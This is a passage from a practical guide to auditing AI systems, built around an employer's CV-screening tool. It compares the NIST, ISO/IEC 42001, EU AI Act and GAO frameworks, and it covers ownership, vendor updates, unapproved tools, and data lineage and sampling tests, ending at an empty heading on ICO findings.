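The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which represents US accountants, published a two-part practice aid for auditors of financial statements in October 2026. Bacudo (2026) reports in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that one part covers companies that use AI in financial reporting and the other covers auditors who use AI themselves. In the aid, the AICPA tells auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI and to consider the quality and completeness of its data. The AICPA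 plans to add more detail on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. The CV-screening tool would normally fall outside the aid's scope because it does not produce financial figures.

### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), a US government consultation, describes it as a voluntary process. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's purpose and setting, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to risks. Among other things, an organisation that follows the framework documents its test sets and metrics, decides who can deactivate a system, and tracks incidents and errors.

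NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, and the framework does not specify how accurate a system must be. If the vendor says its tool is "aligned with NIST", the auditor still has to ask which parts of the framework the vendor means and which records support the claim. NIST's 2026 draft on documentation, AI 300-1, may eventually make such claims easier to check, but it is not yet a settled criterion.

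ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Organisations can seek certification against it, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certification bodies. The evidence auditors ask for includes an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audit results and records of management reviews.

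An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls on matters such as data provenance, event logs and suppliers. The organisation decides which controls it needs and explains its choices in a "statement of applicability". An auditor should read this statement along with the certificate. For example, a vendor that licenses its model from another company might have excluded the control on where the training data came from, in which case its certificate would not be evidence about those data.

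### What the EU AI Act requires

Verma and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires documentation, risk assessments and governance structures. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed the start dates for these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as lifts and toys. The duties generally apply to a tool already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly.

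The provider must write a technical file before it puts the system on the market, and then keep the file up to date. Annex IV specifies what goes into it, including:

- the system's intended purpose, its version and the way it interacts with other software;
- the main design choices, and where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the test procedures, the measures of accuracy and of possible discrimination, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
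- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the system's known limits, including its accuracy for particular groups;
- the risk management system, the changes made over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it after sale.

These requirements are more specific than those in most voluntary frameworks. An auditor can interview whoever signed a test report. The list of changes should include the update that raised the CV-screening tool's recommendations. But the vendor writes the whole file about its own product, so the auditor has to treat it as an internal record and test it.

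The provider also needs a quality management system that includes written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring and reporting serious incidents, and sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Unlike the technical file, which describes one product, this system describes how the company is supposed to make and supervise its products.

The system undergoes a conformity assessment before sale. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its own technical file, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match the file. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets the applicable rules. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and many Annex I products. The CE marking on a CV-screening tool is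 therefore the vendor's own statement, for which it is legally responsible, not the result of a third-party audit.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The vendor's update counts as one if the original assessment had not planned for the change and the change affects the tool's compliance or its intended purpose. The higher recommendation rate alone would not show that it does. The auditor would have to compare the update with the changes described in the technical file, which the employer may not have. Public authorities can demand the file from the vendor for ten years after the tool goes on the market. The employer is entitled to the instructions for use, but needs a contract or the vendor's cooperation to get the rest of the file.

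### Where the frameworks are detailed and where they are thin

Each framework provides more evidence on some of the five matters than on others. The AICPA aid is not in the table because it concerns financial statements.

| Framework | Ownership | Data | Testing | Monitoring | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed, with re-performance | Detailed on drift and records | Thin: mostly corrective action |
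| Six-office catalogue | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed, with change control | Thin: no area of its own |
| The IIA | Detailed on governance | General | Thin | General | General |
| NIST framework | Detailed | General | Detailed on what to measure | General | General |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Detailed | Controls, no quality level | Thin: the organisation sets the criteria | General | General |
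| COSO guidance | Detailed | Detailed for generative AI | General | Detailed | Some: log of problems and fixes |
| EU AI Act | General | Detailed | Detailed | Plan required | Detailed on reporting |

An auditor of the CV-screening tool could reasonably combine the GAO procedures with Annex IV, but would need to add questions about incidents. None of the frameworks states how accurate such a tool must be, so the employer has to set that figure or take it from another source.

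### From a certified process to a working system

Suppose the vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and tells the employer that its CV-screening tool therefore works. The conclusion follows only if several other things are true:

1. The certificate covers the part of the company that made this tool.
2. The vendor's procedures would produce a good tool if staff followed them.
3. Staff did follow them when they made this tool.
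4. The vendor's idea of a good tool matches the employer's.
5. Nothing important has changed since the certification audit.

The certificate's scope is the easiest of these to check because it is written on the certificate. A large vendor may have certified only one office or one product line.

There is less evidence that good procedures produce good systems. A procedure might require a test before every release without specifying how many CVs to use or which groups of applicants to include, and a poor tool could pass. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) relies on the widely accepted premise that design and governance shape how a system behaves, but adds that validating it rigorously would require following systems over time in several fields. The premise is plausible, but an auditor cannot use it to determine how much a given procedure improves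 a given tool.

Auditors usually examine a sample of a company's work, so the certification body may never have looked at the records for this tool. Even if staff followed every procedure, the vendor may have trained the tool for the wrong goal, such as agreeing with past recruiters when the employer wanted people who would do well in the job. In this case, an update since the certification audit has also raised the share of applicants the tool recommends.

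The employer's auditor could look for evidence on each of these points, but must measure the tool's performance to establish that the current version meets the employer's own target. Once the auditor has measured it, the certificate adds little to the conclusion that the tool works now. The certificate is still useful as evidence of how the vendor is likely to handle the next version.

The 2017 breach at Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, shows what can happen when staff do not follow a documented procedure. Equifax's policy required staff to patch critical flaws within 48 hours. That March, the company learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, widely used web software, and emailed more than 400 employees about it. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2019 report, the developer who knew Equifax used Struts was not on the mailing list, and the developer's manager did not forward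 the email. A later scan failed to find the flaw. From May to July, attackers used the flaw to enter an online portal where people disputed their credit records, and took personal data on about 147 million people.

An auditor who had read only Equifax's patching policy would probably have approved its design. In 2015, two years before the breach, the company's own auditors checked whether staff followed the process and found a backlog of over 8,500 known vulnerabilities that staff had not fixed in time. Managers failed to act on the weakness, and the company did not carry out a follow-up audit. The case is not an argument against auditing processes, because the 2015 audit did find the weakness.

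Equifax's failure did not involve AI, but a rule that a manager must approve each update to a CV-screening tool could fail in the same way. The vendor might send the update notice to a manager who has left or who does not know which teams use the tool.

Governments have a similar gap between arrangements and results. In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), audit offices from 12 countries compared how well their governments had prepared for AI. All the countries reported having a dedicated oversight body, but only about half had published AI guidelines. The auditors concluded that ethics often remained a commitment to principles "without consistent, testable assurance". Many projects measured efficiency more than service quality or risk, and projects did not consistently include monitoring. The comparison relied on a shared list of questions, and some offices could not get answers to all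 of them, so it gives a broad picture but does not measure particular systems.

### Audit-washing and the value of process evidence

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a system look trustworthy without examining it closely enough to justify that impression. The vendor in the example would be audit-washing if it advertised its certificate as evidence that its tool is fair. The German Marshall Fund argues that algorithmic audits will become reliable only if people settle who audits, what they examine, why, and how. Answering those questions would reveal the problem here, because the certification body examined the vendor's management and not how the tool treats groups A and B.

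Audit-washing can happen without anyone being dishonest. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional auditors may standardise ambitious methods until little of them remains, and that subcontracting chains and tight timelines may dilute the work. An audit firm with a fixed fee and a few weeks will find it easier to check that the vendor has a bias policy than to obtain 10,000 applications and test the tool on them.

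An audit of outcomes alone covers what applicants care about, which is how the tool treats them rather than the vendor's paperwork. But its results may no longer apply once the vendor updates the tool. Evidence that the vendor has tested every update for two years, and held back the ones that failed, remains relevant after the next update.

Auditors also need process records to repeat outcome tests. To repeat the vendor's accuracy test, an auditor needs the version of the tool, the test data and a description of the method. GAO asks agencies to document their test plans so that outside assessors can reasonably reproduce the results, and Beckstrom also links good documentation to reproducibility. Without these records, the auditor can still run a new test but cannot check whether the vendor's published figure was correct.

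The case for requiring test records, version histories and dated approvals is much stronger than the case for requiring policies and committee charters, which do not help anyone repeat a test and may not describe what staff do. An auditor with limited time should therefore prefer records that staff created while doing the work.

### A prototype that grades process and outcome

Kim and colleagues released a prototype "assurance" framework in January 2026 for outside assessors who want to examine both. They use "audit" to mean a narrower check of outcomes, usually after deployment.

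The assessor first finds named people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities that the system affects. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI to monitoring, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then grades process and outcome separately, using a table of good practices with four grades from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

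For example, one row concerns whether the system fits the organisation's work. The process grade depends on whether the team studied how people do the task now and got approval for the changes, and the outcome grade on whether the system does fit. A vendor's team could consult every recruiter at the employer and still deliver a tool that slows them down, so it would get a high process grade and a low outcome grade.

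Finally, the assessor combines the grades into one of four overall ratings. The first is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which the assessor can use instead of rating a system on whatever documents its owner chose to share.

The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already withdrawn, and they interviewed four of the firm's employees. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people there. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. Most considered the framework comprehensive, although one found it too high-level.

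The interviews did uncover problems. The firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and one designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user had no way to get concrete information about the model's effects. Three successive teams had worked on that model, and one interviewee struggled to answer questions about stages completed long before. This also supports keeping written records, since people leave and forget what was done.

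But Kim and colleagues did not collect data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they tested the interviews and the process grades but not the part of the framework that would show whether a good process had led to a good outcome. The first pilot is also weaker evidence than the second, because the researchers used its interviews to design the grading table and then applied the table to the same system. The trials suggest that structured interviews can find problems that a model test would miss, but they do not establish that the combined grades are accurate.

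Companies may also have little reason to volunteer. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment of this kind. Kim and colleagues suggest starting assessments early, when problems cost less to fix, and studying whether regularly publishing the reports would put pressure on companies to improve. Publication would also let customers see the outcome grades, or see that a vendor had not allowed the access needed to assign them.

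## Who owns the system and answers for it

A system owner is the named person with the duty and authority to approve, change and stop an AI system. For the CV-screening tool, this could be the employer's head of recruitment. But other people help run the tool, and an auditee may name any of them when an auditor asks who owns it.

The vendor's developers wrote the software and trained the model, and the vendor supplies the tool under a contract. The recruiters use the tool. A risk reviewer, perhaps in the compliance department, examines it and can object to it but does not run it. An approver signs one decision, such as accepting an update. The head of recruitment may delegate that signature to a deputy but still answers for the tool every day it is in use. In a small company one person may fill several of these roles, but an owner who is also the risk reviewer would be checking their own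 decisions.

### Authority to stop the system

Suppose the employer's role chart names the head of recruitment as the tool's owner, but only the IT department can disable it, and IT acts only on the finance director's instructions. The head of recruitment finds a serious fault, and the finance director takes a week to agree to stop the tool. At 10,000 applications a month, the tool scores about 2,300 more people in that week. The head of recruitment had a duty to prevent this but could not. An auditor should report that the tool has no effective owner.

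Organisations sometimes have good reasons to limit an owner's authority to stop a system. A hospital would not want one manager to switch off a system that ranks emergency patients, and a company might want two signatures before anyone halts its hiring. The system can still have a real owner if that person can suspend it, or return it to an earlier version, while others decide what to do next. If a second person must agree, the auditor checks that somebody can reach them quickly.

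A role chart is weak evidence of authority. Better evidence includes a written delegation, an account with permission to disable the tool, and a contract that lets the employer pause the service. The auditor can also ask the owner to switch off a test copy, or look for records of an earlier suspension. Another useful question is what recruiters would do with 10,000 applications a month if the tool were off, because an owner with no fallback will probably hesitate to stop it.

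### The Purolea warning letter

Authority is of limited use to an owner who does not know what the system should do. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a Michigan company that had made homeopathic drugs. According to the letter, the company told inspectors in October 2025 that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. It had used AI to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

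The inspectors found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably produces what it should. The company said in its defence that it did not know the law required this, because its AI agent "never told" it.

The FDA did not accept this. It said a company using AI to write documents must check that they are accurate and comply with the rules, and it cited Purolea's failure to do so as a violation. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces or recommends for this work. The FDA also told the owner that she was responsible for the quality of the drugs regardless of any agreement with a contract facility. That statement was about outside manufacturers and laboratories, but an employer that blames its software vendor is in much the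 same position.

The letter is weaker evidence about the harm AI can do, because the company had serious problems that had little to do with who wrote its documents. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

Purolea had an owner with the authority to stop production, and the company has since stopped it. But it lacked a reviewer who knew the rules well enough to notice that a required step was missing. Reading the AI's documents carefully might not have revealed the omission, since they could be accurate in everything they covered. A reviewer needs to compare them with a separate source, in this case the regulations.

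### Records of responsibility

Practice 1.2 in the GAO framework covers roles, responsibilities and delegated authority, and gives the auditor three things to do:

- Collect organisation charts, the charters of governance boards, and policies that define who does what in designing, developing, deploying, assessing and monitoring the system.
- Review these documents to see whether the roles are clear and whether the structure allows timely corrections and oversight.
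- Interview managers and others involved to find out whether people at all levels understand the roles.

The interviews matter because employees may not know what the chart says. An auditor could ask three recruiters separately whom they would call if the tool began rejecting every applicant from one university. Three different answers would be good evidence that the chart does not describe how the employer works. But all three procedures mainly concern how the employer has arranged responsibility, so the auditor also needs records of decisions to find out whether the owner has used this authority.

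The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, has a longer list of documents for auditors to request. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* includes job descriptions for technical, procurement and senior staff, minutes of meetings at various levels, the product release process, change logs, a contracts log, supplier contracts and training materials. Because the list is about data protection, it has no separate item for an inventory of AI systems or for a record of who can stop a system, so an auditor examining ownership should add both.

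| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Which systems the employer knows about, and who owns each | Whether there are others |
| Role chart and job descriptions | Who is supposed to decide | Whether that person can act, or ever has |
| Approval records | Who accepted a version, and when | What the approver understood |
| Committee minutes | What members heard and decided | Whether anyone carried out the decision |
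| Risk acceptance | Who agreed to tolerate a known weakness | Whether they judged its size correctly |
| Contract terms on access and changes | What the employer can demand from the vendor | Whether it has ever done so |
| Training records | Who took which course | Whether they can recognise a bad result |

A risk acceptance is a signed statement that the organisation will keep using a system despite a known weakness. It should describe the weakness, give the reason for tolerating it and set a date to review it. For example, the CV-screening tool recommends 33% of applicants from group A and 25% from group B. If the head of recruitment knew this and kept the tool running, a dated acceptance would record the decision and the grounds for it, though it would not make an unlawful difference lawful. Without one, the auditor may be unable to tell whether anyone considered the difference.

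Committee minutes need particular care, because a group can approve something without any member feeling responsible for it. "The committee noted the vendor's update" is poor evidence of ownership. A minute that gives a named manager a task and a deadline is better evidence, and the auditor can check whether the manager completed the task.

Training records are useful only if the course matches the job. A certificate in data protection, for example, does not show that the head of recruitment can read an accuracy report. GAO has auditors compare training programmes with the skills people need for their roles, and the ICO asks for a training needs analysis, which can serve the same purpose.

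### Tracing one rejected applicant

An auditor can test ownership by tracing one decision back to the person who approved the version of the system that made it. For example, the auditor could trace the tool's decision not to recommend somebody who applied to the employer a week after the vendor's update.

1. The auditor takes the applicant's reference number from the careers website and finds the matching entry in the tool's log, with the time, score and version.
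2. The vendor's release history should confirm that this version was live at that time.
3. The auditor looks for the employer's approval of that version, preferably in a record that neither the tool nor the vendor writes.
4. The role chart and written delegations should establish that the approver had the authority to give it on that date.
5. The auditor finds out which recruiter turned the tool's result into a rejection, and what that recruiter looked at.

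The trail can break at any of these steps. If the log records the product's name but not its version, the auditor may have to rely on the vendor's dates. If the only approval is for the earlier version, nobody at the employer accepted the one that scored this applicant, so the approval control failed even if the applicant was plainly unsuitable.

The last step can change what the owner has to answer for. If recruiters never open the CVs of people the tool passes over, the tool was in practice making 7,000 rejections a month before the update. The owner should then treat its results as decisions, even though the employer may describe it as advisory.

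An intact trail covers only one version of the system, so the auditor repeats the test with applicants from before and after every update in the vendor's history.

### Finding systems missing from the inventory

The trace works only for systems the auditor knows about. To find the rest, the auditor compares the inventory with records that other departments keep for other purposes.

Purchase records, including expense claims, can reveal subscriptions a team bought for itself. Network records show connections from the employer's computers to AI services, though not necessarily what staff did there. Account records show which outside services can sign in to the employer's systems or hold access keys to its data. Several items on the ICO's list also help, including the contracts log, the software asset registers and the list of outside suppliers. Some unmatched entries will be false alarms, such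 as a payment to an AI company for a training course, so the auditor has to follow up each one.

The auditor can usefully start this test with the rejected applicant too. Suppose the employer's inventory lists only the CV-screening tool. The auditor traces the application from the careers website and finds that another program first extracted the dates and job titles from the CV. The auditor then finds from expense claims that a recruiter pays for a chatbot, and the recruiter says it summarises CVs before meetings. Either system could have affected the result. For example, if the first program misread the applicant's last job, the CV-screening tool may have worked correctly but used wrong information.

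Some AI use may not appear in any of the three kinds of record. A supplier may add an AI feature to software that the employer already uses, with no new invoice, account or web address. The auditor has to ask suppliers about this or read their release notes. A recruiter who uses a free chatbot on a personal phone may leave the employer with no record of it, and the auditor will probably learn about it only if the recruiter admits it.

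The auditor should also check that each system in the inventory is still in use, because entries remain after people stop using the tools. Outdated entries make it harder to see which systems need an owner now.

### What audit offices in 12 countries found

Gaps of this kind are common in government. The parallel audit that EUROSAI published in March 2026 ran from May 2024 to December 2025. Twelve audit offices each gathered answers in their own country to 92 questions on nine topics. Ten of the 12 reported whether their government had surveyed its use of AI, and five said it had. Seven described the main security risks in government AI projects, and four of these cited weak governance and accountability, including unclear ownership of AI decisions. With so few answers, the percentages in the joint report mean little, and the national audits are more informative.

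Estonia's government had a public list of more than 130 AI systems, but nobody had updated it for two to three years, so nobody could use it to find out what the state was running. It included systems no longer in use, and specialists the auditors interviewed doubted that some others were AI. The auditors sent their own survey to 58 organisations, and the 48 that replied had fewer than 30 systems in active use. The figures are not directly comparable, because the list covered a different set of organisations and included trials and one-off projects.

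Thirteen of Lithuania's 14 ministries replied to the auditors, and all 13 said they did not collect data on AI in the information systems they managed. The auditors also examined 22 public bodies with AI projects. Nine had not appointed anyone responsible for carrying out the projects, and 18 did not identify and assess the projects' AI risks. A risk acceptance from one of those 18 would be weak evidence, because the body had not established what risks it was accepting.

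Latvia's auditors surveyed 119 state institutions and received 83 replies. Of the respondents, 60% had no person or unit assigned to follow innovations such as AI. But only 17% of all respondents were actively using AI, so many of those without such a person or unit had no system to own. The auditors also reported that the country had no common understanding of what counts as AI. This makes any inventory unreliable, because two departments with the same software may disagree about whether to list it.

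North Macedonia had no public registry of AI projects. In 2023, its government launched a €150,000 digital assistant for investors that no longer works. One of the main reasons was that the government did not renew its contract with the company that developed and maintained it. The UK's National Audit Office warns that public bodies may take on a model from a commercial supplier without understanding how to maintain it.

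### When the vendor changes the model without notice

An employer's control over a bought tool depends largely on its contract with the vendor. Useful terms include advance notice of changes, a version number on every score, test results for each new version, the right to stay on the old version for a time, and the access for auditors that GAO recommends. GAO also asks auditors to assess whether the organisation has checked that information from its vendors is complete, accurate and valid, so the employer should have checked the vendor's test report rather than just filed it. The ICO accepts supplier contracts with redactions where necessary, but an auditor should check that the redactions do not hide the clause on changes.

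If the vendor can update the tool without telling anyone, the head of recruitment cannot approve the new version before recruiters use it. The auditor should then report a flaw in the control's design. Blaming the head of recruitment for a missing signature would be unfair, because whoever accepted the contract is responsible. Until the employer can renegotiate, it can ask the vendor to keep the current version unchanged, and it can watch the results for unexplained changes.

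Vendors reasonably object that a company with thousands of customers can't maintain every old version and may need to repair a security flaw the same day. A contract can allow urgent repairs with notice afterwards but still require advance notice of any change meant to alter the scores.

The contract should also settle who is responsible for applicants' personal information. UK data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the information, from a processor, which acts on a controller's instructions. ICO (2024) audited several developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, and made almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted at least in part. Several vendors had wrongly called themselves processors, and some contracts were vague about who was responsible for what, according to *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI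 in recruitment*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

If the vendor decides for itself to train its next model on the CVs, it is normally a controller for that use, though the employer may believe that it controls everything the vendor does with them. The ICO therefore recommends that the vendor and the recruiter define the vendor's role for each use of personal information and record it in their contract, according to Mondaq's *AI tools in recruitment*. An auditor can check each of the vendor's actual uses of the CVs against the contract.

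### When staff use tools that nobody approved

The recruiter probably used the chatbot to save time. The employer may have an acceptable use policy that forbids pasting CVs into outside services. The ICO's list includes such a policy, along with procedures for monitoring how staff use systems. The policy shows only that a rule existed. The auditor needs training records and an interview to find out whether the recruiter knew about the rule, and evidence that a manager acted on an earlier breach to find out whether anyone enforced it.

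An unapproved tool has no owner, so whoever owns the work it affects is responsible for its use. Here that is the head of recruitment, who answers for how the employer selects applicants, including any part that a chatbot now does. That person should decide whether to stop the use or approve it with conditions, and find out which applicants it has affected so far. The auditor will learn more if the employer does not punish recruiters for answering honestly. If the employer bans the chatbot without considering why recruiters wanted it, they may just use it on their own phones.

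### When an agent uses a shared account

Suppose five recruiters share one account for writing to applicants, and the employer lets an AI agent use it too. The account's log records that an email went to a rejected applicant at 14:05, but not whether the agent or one of the recruiters sent it. The auditor could check which device connected, or notice that the account sent 40 emails in a minute, which would point to the agent. If that evidence is missing or ambiguous, the auditor cannot determine who sent the email.

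A shared account also makes it harder for the owner to use their authority to stop the agent. If the only quick way to cut off its access is to change the password, doing so locks out five recruiters as well, so the owner may delay. Each agent should have its own account, with a named owner and only the permissions its task requires. The ICO's list includes policies on access control and on access through programming interfaces. An auditor can compare these policies with the actual list of accounts and ask who uses each one. Separate accounts will make the agent's future actions traceable, but they will not show who sent the earlier emails.

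## Where the data came from and whether it suits the use

The head of recruitment answers for a tool that learned its rules from other people's CVs. The vendor collected those CVs, probably from applicants to many different companies, and may describe them simply as "high-quality data". That phrase combines four claims, and an auditor has to check each one separately:

- Origin and lawful use: the vendor knows where the CVs came from and had the right to train on them.
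- Correctness: the records match the original CVs, and the labels are right. A label is the answer attached to each example, such as "suitable" or "unsuitable".
- Representativeness: the people in the data resemble the people the tool will score.
- Fitness for purpose: the data measure what the employer wants to know.

Suppose the vendor has 200,000 CVs, each labelled only with whether a recruiter once invited that person to interview. The data are unfit for an employer that wants to know who will do the job well, even if the vendor obtained the CVs lawfully and copied them correctly, and the mix of people is much like the employer's applicants.

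### Training, test and live data

The tool learns from training data, and faults in that data can make it worse. The vendor measures the tool's performance on a held-out test set, which is kept apart from training and used only for that measurement. A fault in the test set does not change the tool, but it makes the vendor's published figure wrong. The live input data are the 10,000 applications that arrive each month, and faults in them can harm applicants even if the tool is good.

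| | Training CVs | Test CVs | Live applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and lawful use | Did the vendor have the right to reuse them? | Did they stay out of training? | Do applicants know how the employer uses their CVs? |
| Correctness | Do the labels follow the instructions? | Do wrong labels distort the result? | Does the software read dates and job titles properly? |
| Representativeness | Are there enough CVs from each group and type of job? | Do they resemble this employer's applicants? | Have the applicants changed since the test? |
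| Fitness | Do the labels measure job performance? | Does the test match the way recruiters use the tool? | Does a CV contain what the job requires? |

### What GAO and Article 10 ask for

GAO has eight practices on data. Five concern the data behind a model: their sources and reliability, how the developer categorises and divides them, which variables the model uses, and any artificial or filled-in values. The other three concern the system in operation: how data streams depend on each other, bias, and security and privacy. GAO has auditors collect samples of live data from different periods and conditions. An auditor who looked only at June's applications to the employer might miss a wave of graduates in September.

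Article 10 of the EU AI Act will apply to the vendor from December 2027. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires providers to manage the origin of their data and, for personal data, to address the original purpose of collection. Providers must also address labelling and cleaning, their assumptions about what the data measure, possible biases, and gaps. The data sets must be relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose, and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page shortens this to "free of errors". The audit criterion has to come from the legal text, because almost every data set would fail the summary's version.

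The data must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. Under Article 42, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law presumes that a system meets this requirement if the provider trained and tested it on data from that setting. A vendor that sells to German warehouses could therefore qualify by training and testing its system on CVs from German warehouse applicants. The presumption does not cover errors or the origin of the data.

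Neither document gives a number for "representative", so the employer has to choose one.

### Records about data

Data lineage is the record of where data came from and every change made to it. For a CV used in training, a good record identifies the customer that supplied it, the contract that allowed the vendor to reuse it, the steps that removed the name and address, and the person or rule that assigned the label. It also lists each version of the data set that included the CV.

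A datasheet explains why a data set was assembled, what it contains, how the data was collected and cleaned, and what it is suitable for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which GAO cites. Auditors can't count on finding such documents. In one analysis of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, only 44.2% had a model card, the equivalent document for a model (cited in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

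A filtering log lists what the vendor removed from the raw data and under which rule. Filters can unintentionally change who is in the data. For example, a rule that drops CVs with a gap of more than two years as "incomplete" would remove many parents and carers.

To check that data was used lawfully, the auditor looks for the licence or contract covering each source and a record of the legal basis for using personal data. That basis may differ between training the tool and screening applicants. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO considers consent an unlikely basis for automated hiring decisions, because candidates may fear that refusing will end their application. It recommends "legitimate interests" instead, so the employer should consider writing an assessment, which the auditor can then read. The auditor can check the facts in that assessment, but a regulator or court decides whether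 the basis is valid.

Retention and deletion records include the schedule and the logs of what the vendor deleted. The auditor can test them by searching for a few applicants whose data the vendor should no longer have. Deleting the data does not change a model already trained on it. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the ICO accepts that removing a person's details from a trained model is still an open problem.

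Deleting data can also make an audit harder. In its audits of recruitment vendors, the ICO recommended deleting training and test data once the vendor no longer needs them. After that, nobody can relabel the CVs or search them for duplicates. A vendor can reasonably argue that it needs a test set for as long as customers use a version of the system tested on it. It could keep the lineage records for longer, without the CVs.

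### Tracing a sample to its source and back

An auditor could test the vendor's lineage records as follows:

1. Draw 60 CVs at random from the 200,000 in the training set. The auditor makes the draw, because a vendor could avoid its worst records.
2. Follow each lineage record to the file that the customer supplied, and check that the contract allows training.
3. Compare the stored job titles and dates with the original CV.
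4. To check completeness, draw another 60 CVs from the customers' original files and look for them in the training set. The filtering log should explain each one that is missing.

If 5% of the stored records were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A clean sample therefore gives the auditor roughly 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. But if 1% of the records (2,000 CVs) were wrong, the auditor would still draw a clean sample more than half the time.

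The employer can run a similar test on live data without needing the vendor's training set. Its auditor takes 60 applications from the careers website and compares each CV with the fields that reached the tool. The comparison would reveal, for example, a program that reads two-column CVs in the wrong order.

### Searching for duplicates between training and test data

If a test CV was also in the training data, the tool may have memorised the answer. GAO warns that poor separation can produce a model that does well in testing and badly in use. The search has three stages:

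1. Compute a hash of every file in both sets and look for matches, which finds exact copies.
2. Strip out formatting and contact details, then look for CVs that share long runs of words. This finds a CV that somebody saved again with a new date.
3. Match by person, using the vendor's candidate identifiers. Somebody who applied to three of the vendor's customers may have sent nearly the same CV each time.

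A vendor that divides its CVs at random will put some of these people in both sets. Dividing by person avoids this.

Near-copies of training CVs in the test set can inflate the vendor's figures. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 test CVs are near-copies. The tool matches the label on 98% of them and 80% of the rest, so the vendor reports (392 + 1,280) / 2,000, or 83.6%. The auditor should use 80%, because few of the employer's applicants will have CVs that closely match those in the training data.

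A CV may legitimately be used for both training and testing. The ICO suggests k-fold cross-validation, in which a developer splits the data into several parts and trains the model several times, each time testing it on a different part left out of training. Each CV is then used for training in some rounds and testing in another, so the auditor looks for copies that appear in both the training and test data in the same round.

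If the vendor will not hand over CVs, the auditor can watch its staff run the search or ask for hashes of the stripped text, which identify only exact matches. Neither method shows whether the developer kept adjusting the tool until it did well on the test set. To check this, the auditor needs a record of every test run, including those with poor results.

### Comparing the data with the people affected

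Before looking at the data, the auditor and the employer agree which characteristics matter, such as job type, country, years of experience and whether the applicant belongs to group A or B. The auditor then compares how common each characteristic is in the training and test sets with how common it is among applicants over several months.

Group B makes up 40% of the employer's applicants. Suppose it makes up only 10% of the vendor's data. For training, 20,000 CVs may still be enough. The 2,000 test CVs are a bigger worry because only 200 are from group B. If the tool is right on 80% of CVs in each group, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way for group B, compared with 1.8 for the other 1,800 CVs. The vendor's test could easily miss a moderate problem in group B.

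GAO points out that data may reflect historic biases and inequities even when every group is present. If recruiters used to turn down good applicants from group B, a tool trained on even a perfectly representative sample of their decisions would learn to do the same.

### Relabelling a sample

To check the labels, the auditor takes 100 CVs from the test set and hides the stored answers. Two experienced recruiters then label the CVs separately, using the vendor's original instructions.

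Suppose the two recruiters agree on 80 of the 100 CVs, and each marks 30 as suitable. If they had each marked 30% at random, they would be expected to agree on 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.52 is modest for a judgement on which somebody's job application depends. Either the instructions are vague or recruiters differ about who is suitable, and in both cases accuracy measured against these labels means less than it appears to.

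If the two recruiters agree with each other but not with the stored labels, the stored labels are probably wrong. But two recruiters can agree because they share a prejudice, so a high kappa doesn't prove the labels are correct. Where the label is a fact, such as whether an employee stayed for a year, the auditor checks personnel records instead. Unusual cases deserve extra attention, and the ICO told vendors to label them clearly.

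### What the ICO found at recruitment vendors

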